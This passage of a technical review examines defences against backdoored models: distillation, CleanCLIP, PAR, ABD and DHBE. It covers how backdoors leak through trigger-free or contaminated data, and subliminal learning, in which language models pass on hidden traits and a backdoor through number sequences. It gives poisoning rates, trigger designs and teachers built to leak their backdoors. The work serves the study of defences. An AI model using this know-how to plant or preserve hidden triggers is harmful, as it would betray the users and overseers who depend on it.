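Most of the improvement comes from fine-tuning the teacher. Distilling into the poisoned encoder hardly changes the ASR, while distilling into a fresh student lowers it by about six more points. This fits Pang and colleagues' finding that the student should not keep all of the suspect model's weights.

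The paper recommends the warmed-up student, but the random student did just as well with the best teacher. The reason to warm up is that the random student sometimes learned very little from the other teachers. Its accuracy on traffic signs fell as low as 19.5%. A few pairs of figures recur under different settings, identical to two decimal places. This suggests copying errors, so small differences between students mean little.

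The best of six losses compares attention maps at every layer, as Neural Attention Distillation does for classifiers. With the warmed-up student, it gave the ASR of 12.1% in the table. Matching the features directly gave an ASR of 13.9% at about the same accuracy. A loss that compares similarities between images, the closest to Saha and colleagues' anchors, gave an ASR of 14.3% and lowered accuracy to 62.8%. Another loss reached a lower ASR of 11.2%, but accuracy fell to 49.2%.

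The paper's abstract reports a much weaker result, a fall from 80.87% to 27.51%. The first number appears to be an average over both attacks and the second an average for BadEncoder alone, with the poisoned encoder as the student.

Han and colleagues' attack success rate includes test images that already belong to the target class, which account for about 10% on a ten-class task. The backdoor may therefore explain very little of the 12.2% and 11.4% that remained on STL10 after the best repair. Repair was less effective on the house-number images, where BadEncoder still succeeded 28.5% of the time.

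An attacker can also make the trigger harder to separate from normal features. Han and colleagues tested distillation against three newer attacks. It cut the ASR of two to around 10%, but the ASR of the third, BLTO, which optimises the trigger together with the feature space, fell only from 52.45% to 40.95%. They think BLTO mixes the backdoor with features that the encoder needs for ordinary images. If so, clean images activate part of the backdoor, and a student that copies the teacher on those images will learn that part too.

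### Captions as weak labels

Some encoders learn from images and text together. The best known, OpenAI's CLIP, has an image encoder and a text encoder trained on web images and their captions. Training makes an image's features similar to those of its own caption and different from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares its features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a stop sign" and "a photo of a speed-limit sign", and picks the closest phrase.

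Captions are a weak form of label, so repairing an encoder with captioned images is not fully label-free. The caption "A stop sign outside a school" names the class, for example, although many captions are vague or wrong, and nobody chose them from a fixed list. Captions are much easier to get than class labels because they come with the images, and they give the defender some information that does not come from the suspect model. But whoever put the image on the web usually wrote the caption too, and that person could be the attacker.

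In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP models from scratch on 3 million image-caption pairs. In most of their attacks, they added a trigger to 1,500 images and replaced the captions with ones that mentioned a banana. The models then classified about 99% of triggered images as bananas. With only 75 poisoned pairs, the attack success rate was still 95%.

To repair a model, they fine-tune it on clean pairs with a loss that has two terms:

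L = λ₁ × L_CLIP + λ₂ × L_SS

L_CLIP is the original training loss. For image j in a batch, with image features I, caption features C and a temperature τ, it is:

−ln [ exp(I_j · C_j / τ) ÷ Σ_k exp(I_j · C_k / τ) ]

The loss is small when image j is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. A corresponding formula compares each caption with all the images. L_SS has the same form, but it compares each image with altered copies of the images in the batch, and each caption with reworded captions. The image alterations include changes of colour and shape.

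The second term is meant to break the link between the trigger and the word "banana" by teaching the image encoder to group images by what they look like, without using any text. A photograph of a dog with a small patch in the corner still looks mostly like a dog, so the encoder should group it with other dogs.

Both terms are necessary. With the caption term alone, the ASR stayed between 70% and 99.8% for the four attacks, even though all the fine-tuning data was clean. With the second term alone, the ASR fell below 1%, but accuracy dropped from about 19% to 11–13% because the image and text features drifted apart. With both terms, accuracy stayed above 18%.

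The amount of clean data matters mainly for patches:

| Trigger | ASR before repair (%) | 10,000 pairs (%) | 50,000 pairs (%) | 100,000 pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.94 | 53.00 | 50.32 | 10.46 |
| Noise overlay | 99.45 | 5.90 | 1.74 | 7.20 |
| Slight warp | 99.17 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Patch, captions unchanged | 83.58 | 27.52 | 20.28 | 11.08 |
| Mean | 95.53 | 21.65 | 18.09 | 7.21 |

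Most of the fall in the average comes from the ordinary patch backdoor, whose figure drops sharply only between 50,000 and 100,000 pairs. The overlay and warp backdoors were already nearly gone with 10,000 pairs.

Fine-tuning with class labels removes the backdoor with far less data. When Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder on 5,000 labelled ImageNet images, the patch's ASR fell to zero, but accuracy was only 12%. With 50,000 labelled images, the ASR was still zero and accuracy rose to 41%, more than twice the original model's.

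An accuracy of 19% is too low for most uses, so they also poisoned OpenAI's released model, which was trained on 400 million pairs. Repairing it with 250,000 clean pairs lowered the patch's ASR from 94.6% to 17% and accuracy from 58.4% to 57%.

### Pushing the model away from its poisoned state

CleanCLIP's second term depends on how it alters images, and the alterations may happen to resemble some triggers more than others. Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) argue in *Perturb and Recover* that this resemblance explains much of CleanCLIP's success. Earlier experiments used triggers made of random noise, while theirs also used stripes, faint triangles and the word "Watermarked" in red.

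CleanCLIP left an attack success rate (ASR) of 61.8% for an overlay of coloured stripes. Adding stripes to the list of alterations lowered the ASR to 0.1%, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot match the alterations to it. Even with stripes added, the red text still worked 34.6% of the time. For a striped patch, multiplying the weight of the second term by up to 1,000 left the ASR roughly constant.

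Their own method, PAR, makes no assumptions about the trigger's appearance. It keeps the caption loss and rewards the model for moving away from its poisoned state. For a batch of B clean pairs, the distance that the image encoder has moved is:

S_image = (1/B) Σ ‖f(x_i) − f_poisoned(x_i)‖²

Here f(x_i) is the current feature vector for image i and f_poisoned(x_i) is the suspect model's. S_text is the same for captions. The full loss is:

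L = L_CLIP − ½ (S_image + S_text)

Each distance counts toward the loss only while it is at or below a threshold τ. Early in training, the model moves away from its old features and gets worse at matching images to captions. Once both distances exceed τ, only the caption loss remains, and the model recovers its accuracy.

All the vectors have length 1, so S_image equals 2 minus twice the average cosine between the old and new features, and it cannot exceed 4. Singh and colleagues set τ to 2.15, which corresponds to an average cosine of about −0.08, so the new features of an image are roughly at right angles to its old ones. The model can still work because classification depends only on how images and captions lie relative to each other.

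For the same reason, the loss does not guarantee that the backdoor disappears. The model could satisfy both terms by rotating all its image and text features together, which would leave every similarity unchanged, including the one between a triggered image and the word "banana". In practice, fine-tuning usually weakens the backdoor. The table compares the two methods on OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, using 250,000 clean pairs.

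| Trigger | ASR before repair (%) | ASR after CleanCLIP (%) | ASR after PAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2 | 14.5 | 6.3 |
| Striped patch | 99.8 | 62.3 | 42.4 |
| Noise overlay | 99.4 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| Striped overlay | 95.6 | 61.8 | 0.1 |
| Triangles | 85.7 | 48.7 | 10.3 |
| Red text | 95.6 | 42.4 | 18.1 |
| Slight warp | 99.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Patch optimised against CLIP | 98.8 | 40.1 | 30.4 |

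Both methods lowered accuracy from about 57% to about 53%. PAR did at least as well as the other method on every trigger, but two patches still worked on 30% or more of images. A higher threshold removes more of the backdoor but lowers accuracy further, and a defender who does not have the trigger cannot tell when the threshold is high enough.

PAR also needs a lot of data. For the striped patch, the ASR was 76.8% with 50,000 pairs, 56.0% with 100,000 and 42.4% with 250,000. Even on a model that never had a backdoor, the repair lowered accuracy from 59.6% to 54.3%.

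### Poisoned pairs in the repair data

Singh and colleagues also tested repair data that was not completely clean. They added 50 poisoned images with the striped overlay to the 250,000 clean pairs, or about one in 5,000, and used this data to repair a model with the same backdoor.

| Repair data | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 95.6 | 57.6 |
| 250,000 clean pairs | 0.1 | 53.5 |
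| The same with 50 poisoned images | 10.7 | 50.8 |

They conclude that PAR still cleans effectively, and it did remove most of the backdoor. But those 50 images raised the ASR from almost zero to more than 10%. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, as the ASR with clean data varied by only about 0.1 points over three runs. The striped overlay is also one of the triggers that PAR removes most completely, so we can infer little from this experiment about how contamination would affect the striped patch, which survives 42% of the time even when the data is clean.

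CleanCLIP's two loss terms do not by themselves protect against poisoned pairs. Bansal and colleagues used the same terms to train models from scratch on the 3 million pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, and three of the four backdoors still had an attack success rate of 88% or more. Training from scratch differs from a short repair, but the result suggests that CleanCLIP works because its repair data is clean.

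In these methods, the harm comes from the caption. Suppose the repair set includes a photograph of a dog with a striped overlay. If the caption mentions a banana, the caption loss strengthens the backdoor, but if it correctly mentions a dog, the same image should help to remove it. Saha and colleagues' distillation has no caption to correct the teacher, so a triggered image is harmful even if only the picture has been tampered with.

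### Text retrievers and robot policies

Clean data does not always weaken a backdoor in a text encoder either. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) fine-tuned a backdoored document-search model on 27,500 clean pairs of queries and matching documents, which are a form of labelled data. The quality score for answers to triggered questions barely changed, from 25.62 before the repair to 25.46 after it, while answers to ordinary questions scored about 54.

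Distillation can also repair models whose outputs are movements. *TMT* (2026) applies it to robot policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a series of actions. As with an encoder, there are no class probabilities to match, so the loss uses the squared difference between the student's and the teacher's actions:

L = ‖student(o) − teacher(o)‖² + ‖student(o′) − teacher(o)‖²

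Here o is what the robot observes in an ordinary scene, and o′ is what it observes in the same scene with the trigger. The teacher is a frozen copy of the backdoored policy and receives only o. The defender carries out the teacher's actions in both scenes to keep them synchronized. The student starts as a copy of the teacher and learns to act as if the trigger were absent.

In simulation, three backdoors had reduced the robot's success rate to between 0% and 0.4% when the trigger was present. After repair, the robot completed 92.2% to 95.5% of its tasks with the trigger present. Success without the trigger changed by at most 2.2 percentage points.

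Nobody has to label the robot's actions, but the repair data differs from ordinary unlabelled data because the defender has to put the trigger into half of the scenes. The similar repair for masked diffusion language models reconstructs the trigger first. *TMT* also describes a detector that works without knowing the trigger, but flagging suspicious robot behaviour does not by itself provide the matched pairs of scenes that the repair requires.

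## Clean images from other sources: lost accuracy and leaked backdoors

A defender without images from the model's original source has to use another public dataset, photographs from the web or computer-generated images. Even if these images contain no planted trigger, using them can lower the repaired model's accuracy, leave the backdoor working, or pass the backdoor on to a new model.

### Distilling on traffic signs and web photographs

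Pang and colleagues repeated their distillation of backdoored CIFAR-10 models, which recognise animals and vehicles, with unlabelled images from three other sources. The first was a sample of 2,500 German traffic signs, and the second was 2,500 images from Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The third, which they named Tiny-ImageNet++, was 20,000 photographs drawn evenly from all 1,000 classes of ImageNet. As before, the student started with about four fifths of the teacher's weights. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after repair for each source, with CIFAR-10 images for comparison.

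| Trigger | CIFAR-10 (%) | Traffic signs (%) | Tiny-ImageNet (%) | Tiny-ImageNet++ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 3.00 | 11.30 | 4.47 | 3.03 |
| Noise overlay | 4.90 | 6.68 | 61.75 | 11.87 |
| Pattern that varies by image | 1.96 | 1.62 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Corner patches (clean-label) | 1.81 | 3.49 | 1.95 | 1.46 |
| Stripes (clean-label) | 0.91 | 0.98 | 14.58 | 17.79 |
| Slight warp | 9.86 | 83.89 | 7.62 | 22.60 |
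| Mean ASR | 3.74 | 17.99 | 15.32 | 9.71 |
| Mean clean accuracy | 91.59 | 82.59 | 91.06 | 91.99 |

One trigger causes most of the damage in each of the two middle columns. Without the warp, the traffic signs would average 4.8%, and without the noise overlay, Tiny-ImageNet would average 6.0%. A defender cannot rely on these lower averages, because they cannot tell whether the attacker used one of those two triggers.

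A student's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the backdoor has been removed. Distilling on traffic signs lowered accuracy by nine points, which might make a defender suspicious. Tiny-ImageNet lowered it by only half a point compared with CIFAR-10 images, yet the noise overlay still worked on more than 60% of test images. Students distilled on Tiny-ImageNet++ were slightly more accurate than those distilled on CIFAR-10 images, but the noise overlay, the stripes and the warp all worked on them much more often.

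Pang and colleagues suggest that traffic signs preserve the warping backdoor because their simple circles and triangles activate the part of the model that responds to warping. They think the 2,500 natural photographs from Tiny-ImageNet were too few to remove the noise-overlay backdoor from the student. The larger set lowered the ASR to 11.87%, but it was also more varied, so the drop may have come from the variety of images rather than their number.

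They tested variety separately by drawing 2,000 images from different numbers of ImageNet classes. Accuracy hardly changed, while the ASR tended to fall as the number of classes rose. Increasing the sample from 500 to 5,000 images usually raised accuracy and lowered the ASR, but for the overlay, stripes and warp triggers the ASR went up with both Tiny-ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet++. They guess that some web photographs contain light noise that resembles these three triggers, so a larger sample includes more such photographs.

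This is plausible, but it doesn't fit well with their view that removing the overlay takes more natural photographs. Doubling the number of CIFAR-10 images also made the warp more effective, so closer imitation of the teacher may explain the effect better than noisy photographs do. The researchers could have checked by counting the unlabelled photographs that the teacher assigned to the target class, but they do not report a count.

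Hard outputs, meaning the teacher's top answer without its probabilities, did not help either. On Tiny-ImageNet they raised the average ASR from 15.32% to 16.53% and lowered accuracy from 91.06% to 88.77%. The ASR for the noise overlay rose to 69.48%. Many of the photographs belong to none of CIFAR-10's classes, so any top answer is wrong, while the teacher's probabilities still carry some information about what the image resembles.

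A backdoor may have survived in these experiments because the student relearned it from the teacher's outputs, or because it remained in the weights that the student kept and the new images did too little to disturb it. The experiments cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

### Labelled repair with images from elsewhere

Correct labels remove the danger that comes from the teacher's outputs, but the loss of accuracy remains. Wei and colleagues compared seven repair methods on backdoored models, giving each method as many images as 5% of the training set. Three of the methods are fine-tuning, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) and Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), all of which Pang and colleagues list as needing labels. The other four also train against a classification error computed from labels:

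- FT-SAM is fine-tuning with an optimiser that looks for weights whose error stays low when they change slightly.
- FST fine-tunes the model while pushing its final layer away from the suspect weights.
- NPD adds a small layer that filters the features inside the model.
- SAU searches for perturbations that act like triggers and trains the model to withstand them.

For CIFAR-10, the external images were ImageNet photographs that the researchers shrank and selected to match the ten classes, so they were much closer to the task than Pang and colleagues' traffic signs. The table shows clean accuracy after six of the methods repaired a model with a patch backdoor. "Held back" means CIFAR-10 images kept out of training.

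| Method | Held back (%) | External (%) | External, calibrated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 89.03 | 82.74 | 86.48 |
| NPD | 87.85 | 84.33 | 86.06 |
| Fine-tuning | 88.72 | 76.42 | 85.06 |
| FT-SAM | 90.20 | 79.66 | 86.99 |
| FST | 86.53 | 77.55 | 84.35 |
| SAU | 86.79 | 79.87 | 83.98 |

The ASR was below 2% in every case, so the external photographs removed this backdoor as well as the familiar ones did. But using them lowered accuracy by more than 12 points for fine-tuning and about 3.5 for NPD. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method changes the model. ANP and NPD make limited changes, while the tuning methods change many weights to fit the new images.

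The same rewriting may explain why unfamiliar images sometimes remove a backdoor that familiar ones leave in place, as happened with plain fine-tuning against the noise overlay. Wei and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images push the weights further from their backdoored starting point. The benefit was inconsistent, and for backdoors that familiar data already removed, unfamiliar data could raise or lower the ASR.

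### Guided Input Calibration

The last column of the table shows the effect of Guided Input Calibration, which Wei and colleagues developed to recover some of the lost accuracy. Before the repair, the defender alters the auxiliary images so that the suspect model recognises them more easily:

min over g of Σ L(f(g(x_i)), y_i), subject to ‖g(x_i) − x_i‖ ≤ δ

Here f is the suspect model, x_i and y_i are the images and their labels, L is the classification error, and g is the alteration, which may change an image by at most δ. For example, a defender may have photographs of stop signs at dusk for a model trained on daylight photographs. The calibration adjusts each photograph slightly to make the model more confident that the photograph shows a stop sign, and the defender then uses the adjusted photographs for the repair. In the experiments, g added a separate perturbation to each image, changed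 no pixel value by more than 0.1 and was optimised over 100 steps.

With external images, calibration raised the accuracy of fine-tuned models by 8.6 points and never raised the ASR for the patch by more than one point. For the noise overlay, it raised FT-SAM's accuracy from 80.45% to 88.71% and its ASR from 10.07% to 10.47%. Accuracy rose most in a test with synthetic images on Tiny-ImageNet models, from 15.39% to 39.62%, which is still too low for a good repair.

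Wei and colleagues also give a theorem for a model with two classes. Let φ be the features the model computes before its final layer, W the weights of that layer and M the greatest length a feature vector can have. If the model gives a calibrated image g(x) and a training image x′ the same probability p, then:

‖φ(g(x)) − φ(x′)‖² ≤ 4M² − (4 ÷ ‖W‖²) × (ln((1 − p) ÷ p))²

If the two probabilities are equal, the two feature vectors have the same component in the direction of W and can differ only in the other directions. As the model becomes more confident, the shared component takes up more of the available length M, so the vectors can differ less.

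The theorem does not require the training image x′ to be clean, and the training set includes the attacker's poisoned images, which the model also classifies with high confidence. Adding a faint copy of the trigger to an auxiliary image of the target class would also reduce the classification error, so calibration could in principle do this. The limit δ makes that harder, and Wei and colleagues found no characteristics of poisoned data in their calibrated images.

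Without labels, the method loses its protection against the teacher's mistakes. A defender could replace y_i with the suspect model's own prediction, but if a web photograph already activates the backdoor slightly, calibration would then alter the photograph to activate it more strongly.

### Patches cut from a single image

A backdoor can pass from a teacher to a student that shares none of its weights, through images that contain no trigger. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied data-free distillation, a way to compress a model when its training data is unavailable. They planted ten kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 classifiers and distilled each classifier into a smaller network.

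One of their methods uses 10,000 small patches cut from a single large image. During training, they mixed the patches using CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another. The table compares these patches with 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images for two triggers, a small grid in the corner and a watermark-like pattern. The last column adds the researchers' defence, Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD (ABD).

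| Trigger and measure | CIFAR-10 images (%) | Single-image patches (%) | Patches with ABD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark: ASR | 11.1 | 100 | 21.8 |
| Watermark: clean accuracy | 77.5 | 82.3 | 62.3 |
| Grid: ASR | 4.3 | 99.6 | 14.5 |
| Grid: clean accuracy | 74.6 | 79.8 | 78.2 |

The students must have learned the backdoor from the teacher's outputs on the patches, since they inherited none of its weights. Once again, the backdoor could not be detected from low accuracy, because the students with a nearly perfect backdoor were also the more accurate ones.

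The other data-free methods generate their own images. Across the three methods, between three and eight of the ten triggers had an ASR above 90% on the student. Traffic-sign models were even more vulnerable, and every backdoor Hong and colleagues tested on them passed to the student through generated images.

### Harmful inputs and harmful outputs

Hong and colleagues explain the leak in two ways, depending on where the images come from. With generated images, the inputs themselves may become harmful. The generator looks for images on which the teacher and student disagree most:

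max over x of KL(teacher(x) ‖ student(x))

Before the student has learned the backdoor, both models classify an ordinary stop sign as "stop", with little disagreement. When the yellow sticker is added, the teacher's output changes to "speed limit" while the student's remains "stop". Searching for disagreement therefore favours patterns that work like the sticker, and the student learns the teacher's output for each one the generator finds. This argument shows only that the backdoor can transfer. In one experiment with generated images, the grid trigger had an ASR of 96.9% on the student, and the stripe trigger had 0%.

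The teacher isn't used to cut patches from an image, so Hong and colleagues attribute that leak to the teacher's harmful outputs. A teacher is usually uncertain about an image unlike anything in its training set. Hong and colleagues suspect that some of these images activate the same neurons as triggered ones, and that the teacher's probabilities for them therefore contain part of the backdoor.

To test this, they trained a simple detector to distinguish the teacher's outputs on 9,000 triggered images from its outputs on 10,000 clean ones, then applied it to the teacher's outputs on the patches. The detector flagged three to four times as many patches for the watermark as for a faint trigger that did not reach the student. This supports their explanation, but the comparison covers only two triggers, and the detector uses the teacher's final outputs rather than its neurons. The same test on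 generated images gave no clear result.

### Suppressing the backdoor during distillation

ABD has one part for each explanation. The Shuffling Vaccine, the part for suspicious inputs, relies on the observation that a backdoor tends to depend on a few strong channels inside the network, while ordinary recognition uses many. The defender makes copies of the teacher and shuffles the channels in their last layers. This ruins most ordinary predictions but often leaves the backdoor intact, so an image that still gets the same answer is suspicious. In one test, a score based on this idea separated triggered from clean images with an AUC of 0.984, where 1 is perfect.

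For images from a fixed set, such as the patches, the defender keeps the suspicious ones but divides their loss by a constant to reduce their influence. For generated images, the defender changes the generator's objective to discourage suspicious ones.

The other part, Self-Retrospection, runs near the end of training and tries to undo any backdoor that the student has already learned:

min over θ, max over δ, of (1/n) Σ KL(student(x_i) ‖ student(x_i + δ))

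The formula has the same structure as I-BAU's, in which the perturbation δ is chosen to maximise the loss and the weights θ to minimise it. It uses the student's own outputs on the unperturbed images in place of correct labels.

Neither the Shuffling Vaccine nor Self-Retrospection is reliable alone. With generated images, the Shuffling Vaccine cut the ASR for the grid trigger from 87.8% to 0.3%, but left it at 57.0% for the watermark trigger. Self-Retrospection left the two at 76.2% and 44.1%, and the combined methods reduced them to 0.7% and 22.5%. Shuffling is random and sometimes misses the backdoor, so the defender has to check each shuffled copy, but has no known triggered image to test it on.

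ABD also lowers accuracy. For the watermark, it lowered the accuracy of the student distilled on patches by 20 points, and the trigger still worked on more than a fifth of images. A defender may lose accuracy without any benefit, since some backdoors do not leak even without ABD. One faint trigger had an ASR of 0.3% in an undefended student trained on generated images. ABD lowered that student's accuracy from 82.0% to 70.7%, and the ASR rose slightly to 1.9%.

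An attacker can also train the teacher so that its backdoor passes to the student through this kind of distillation. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher*, trained teachers whose features and outputs for triggered images differed as much as possible from those for clean images. A generator trained to maximise disagreement between teacher and student then drifts towards images that resemble triggered ones. In 11 of 12 combinations of trigger and distillation method, the student's ASR was 99.9% or higher, and ABD struggled to prevent the leak.

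Their own defence relies on a side effect of that training, which makes the teacher's answers to images resembling triggered ones unusually hard to change with a small perturbation. The student learns to match the teacher only on generated images whose answers change easily, and is trained to differ from it on the rest. This lowered the ASR to between 2.2% and 68.5%, depending on the trigger and method, but the students' accuracy was only 47% to 78%, compared with about 90% for their teachers.

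### Searching for patches during distillation

Yan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DHBE*, lost far less accuracy by repairing the full-sized model instead of training a smaller one. Their student starts with all of the teacher's weights. One generator invents images on which the student and teacher disagree, and another invents small patches that change the student's outputs as much as possible. The student is trained to minimise:

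L = ‖teacher(x) − student(x)‖₁ + λ ‖student(x) − student(x + p)‖₁

Here x is an invented image, p is an invented patch, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of outputs. The first term trains the student to match the teacher's ordinary behaviour, and the second trains it to ignore patches. When the student is an exact copy of the teacher, the first term is zero but the backdoor makes the second term large, so the student needs no random reset.

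The penalty assumes that a trigger changes an image much less than a change of class does. Yan and colleagues estimate that a square trigger would have to be about 10 × 10 pixels to change a CIFAR-10 image by as much as the distance between cats and dogs, the two closest classes. Their generator makes 5 × 5 pixel patches.

They tested the method on nine CIFAR-10 models, with three attacks and three patch sizes. The average ASR fell from 87.31% to 1.59% and accuracy from 94.95% to 94.27%. Fine-tuning on 2,000 clean labelled images left an ASR of 14.31% and an accuracy of 90.57%. When they distilled with invented images and no defence against patches, the ASR averaged about 50% and reached 98% for some triggers, much like the leaks in Hong and colleagues' experiments.

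Yan and colleagues also stamped several copies of the trigger on each test image. For models repaired by fine-tuning, the average ASR rose from 2.2% with one copy to 60.5% with nine. For models repaired by their own method, it rose only from 0.05% to 1.2%. A low ASR with the attacker's original trigger can therefore mean that the backdoor is weaker but still present.

The repair took about six hours on one graphics card. It also worked on face recognition and larger photographs, although accuracy fell by about four points with 5 × 5 patches on Mini-ImageNet. All the triggers in these tests were patches. The method offers no obvious protection against a warp or a faint overlay, the triggers that survived most often when Pang and colleagues changed the source of their images.

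### Why Pang and colleagues' results are milder

Hong and colleagues' grid trigger is much like Pang and colleagues' patch trigger, and both teams poisoned 10% of the training set. But the ASR was 99.6% in the student trained on patches from a single image, and between 3% and 11% in the students distilled on traffic signs or web photographs.

Pang and colleagues' student keeps most of the teacher's weights and mainly has to repair the damage from the reset. Hong and colleagues' student starts from scratch and has to learn the whole task from the teacher's outputs on strange images, so anything in those outputs affects it more. But starting from scratch does not cause the leak by itself, since the same kind of student had an ASR of only 4.3% after training on clean CIFAR-10 images.

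Thousands of photographs of different objects are also much more varied than patches of a single image, and Pang and colleagues' own test suggests that variety helps. CutMix may make small triggers more likely to leak, since it pastes sharp-edged rectangles into the patches. Hong and colleagues suspect that altered images sometimes approximate the watermark, which looks like random noise. They think the grid is less likely to arise this way, yet it leaked almost completely.

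Hong and colleagues also trained their student for much longer. They ran 500 passes over 10,000 patches, for a total of 5 million image presentations, while Pang and colleagues ran 100 passes over 2,500 traffic signs or Tiny-ImageNet photographs, for a total of 250,000. If the teacher's outputs contain a faint trace of the backdoor, Hong and colleagues' student has far more chances to learn it.

Any of these differences could explain the gap, and neither paper varies them one at a time. Training Pang and colleagues' partly reset student on the single-image patches would test whether its inherited weights protect it. Until then, their milder results are evidence only about short repairs with varied photographs, and may not hold for other trigger-free images.

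### Unrelated data and shared starting weights

The leaks described so far might depend on images that partly resemble a trigger. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) describes an effect that requires no such resemblance, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated data. Dubiński and colleagues recount an example in which a language model told to prefer owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. This worked when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

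According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues later found that the transfer depends on a few positions in the teacher's text where teachers with different traits would choose different words or word fragments. Hiding those positions from the student mostly prevented the transfer.

A backdoor should be harder to pass on this way than a general preference, because it changes the teacher's behaviour only when the trigger is present. But Dubiński and colleagues' student learned one from number sequences, answering in French after a female name. It also did so for 20.2% of prompts with female names that were not in the teacher's training data, so it had learned something more general than a list of names.

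Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, found much weaker transfer through numbers. Their teachers refused almost every request that contained a trigger made of common words. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities on number sequences refused between 2% and 9% of triggered requests, and students trained only on the numbers refused at most 2%. When students matched the teacher's probabilities on ordinary instructions, the rate rose to between 19% and 85.5%. Those instructions contained no examples of the backdoor, but they contained the trigger's individual words.

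Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about the effect. It applies when the student and teacher start from the same weights, the teacher's weights have changed only slightly since then, and the student takes one small training step to match the teacher's outputs.

The reasoning is easiest to follow with a squared-error loss. Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J describe how the outputs on some input x respond to each weight. For a small Δ, the teacher's outputs on x differ from the student's by about JΔ. One training step of size η then changes the student's weights by η JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is:

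Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever x shows, and it moves the student towards the teacher unless the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs for x.

Real distillation takes thousands of steps. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as a local result that does not guarantee the direction of later steps once the teacher has moved far from its starting point. Kitkana and Arora tracked the student's updates through whole training runs of their small digit classifier and found that the updates stayed aligned with the teacher's trait and that this alignment contributed to the transfer.

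Nobody in this literature has tested whether the theorem has any bearing on Pang and colleagues' partly copied student, so what follows is inference. That student starts from the trained teacher's weights with about a fifth of them replaced, not from the teacher's weights before training. If the replacement were a small change, the same calculation would apply, and distillation on any image would tend to move the student back towards the backdoored teacher. But replacing a fifth of the weights with random values is a large change, which puts the student outside the theorem's conditions. The low ASR for most triggers suggests that any such effect is usually weak.

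The theorem does not cover Hong and colleagues' students, because they have a different architecture from their teachers and so cannot share starting weights. Giving the student a fresh network would remove the theorem's main condition, but such a student still acquired the backdoor through the single-image patches.

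## What triggered images in the unlabelled set do

Most of the repairs described so far used images without the trigger, but a defender often cannot be sure that a set is free of it. The attacker may have posted photos of stickered traffic signs on the web, or the defender may have saved images that the model received while someone was already exploiting the backdoor. A car camera that takes 30 pictures a second can record 25 images of one stickered stop sign in less than a second as the car drives past.

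The suspect model gives these images the wrong answer, and distillation trains the student to reproduce it.

### The loss on a contaminated set

Let e be the contamination rate, here the share of unlabelled images that carry the trigger. Averaged over the whole set, Pang and colleagues' distillation loss is:

L = (1 − e) × L_clean + e × L_triggered

L_clean is the average KL divergence between teacher and student on the clean images, and L_triggered is the average on the triggered ones. Neither can be negative, so the total is zero only if the student matches the teacher on both.

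When e is zero, the second term disappears, and the student can reach zero loss with or without the backdoor. When e is above zero, a student that ignores the sticker cannot reach zero loss. The student has the same architecture as the teacher, so it can in principle match the teacher on every image. The lowest possible loss therefore requires copying the teacher's wrong answers, whether e is 10% or 0.1%. A much smaller student might be unable to match the teacher on every image, and e would then influence which ones it fails to match.

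The earlier traffic-sign example shows how this works. The teacher gave an ordinary stop sign the scores 4, 2 and 0 for "stop", "speed limit" and "warning", and a stickered one the scores 0, 6 and 0. Suppose the student has learned to match the teacher perfectly on clean signs and ignores the sticker, so that it gives both signs the scores 4, 2 and 0. With the temperature at 2, the numbers for the stickered sign are:

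| | Stop | Speed limit | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.045 | 0.909 | 0.045 |
| Student's probability | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Slope of the loss | +0.310 | −0.332 | +0.022 |

The loss on this image is 1.04. If 1% of the set consists of such images, the average loss is about 0.01, all of it from the stickered signs. The slopes on the clean images are all zero, so only the stickered images still change the student's weights. The clean images only keep the student from labelling ordinary stop signs "speed limit" as well. The student can fit both kinds of image by making its answer depend on the sticker, as the backdoor does.

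The sticker is the one feature all the triggered images share, and a network usually learns one feature more easily than 25 separate exceptions. The attacker relied on the same tendency when planting the backdoor. A student could also reach a low loss by memorising the triggered images one at a time, and it would then have no working backdoor on new images.

### Twenty-five images among 2,500

The formula gives the result that training approaches, but not how quickly. Pang and colleagues used 2,500 images, batches of 256 and 100 passes, or about 1,000 updates. The table shows how often triggered images would appear in the student's training under these settings, based on calculation rather than an experiment.

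| Triggered images in the set | Contamination rate | Average per batch | Presentations over the whole repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.1 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 0.5 | 500 |
| 25 | 1% | 2.6 | 2,500 |
| 125 | 5% | 12.8 | 12,500 |

With 25 triggered images, about 93% of full batches contain at least one, so almost every update pushes the student towards the backdoor. Unlike clean images, triggered images train the student to rebuild the connections to the trigger that the random reset broke. The student still has about four fifths of the teacher's weights, so it may not have much to rebuild.

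Some of the 2,500 presentations would have little effect. The repair crops and flips images at random, which can cut off a corner patch or move it to a corner where the teacher doesn't respond to it. Triggered images that already belong to the target class would also have little effect.

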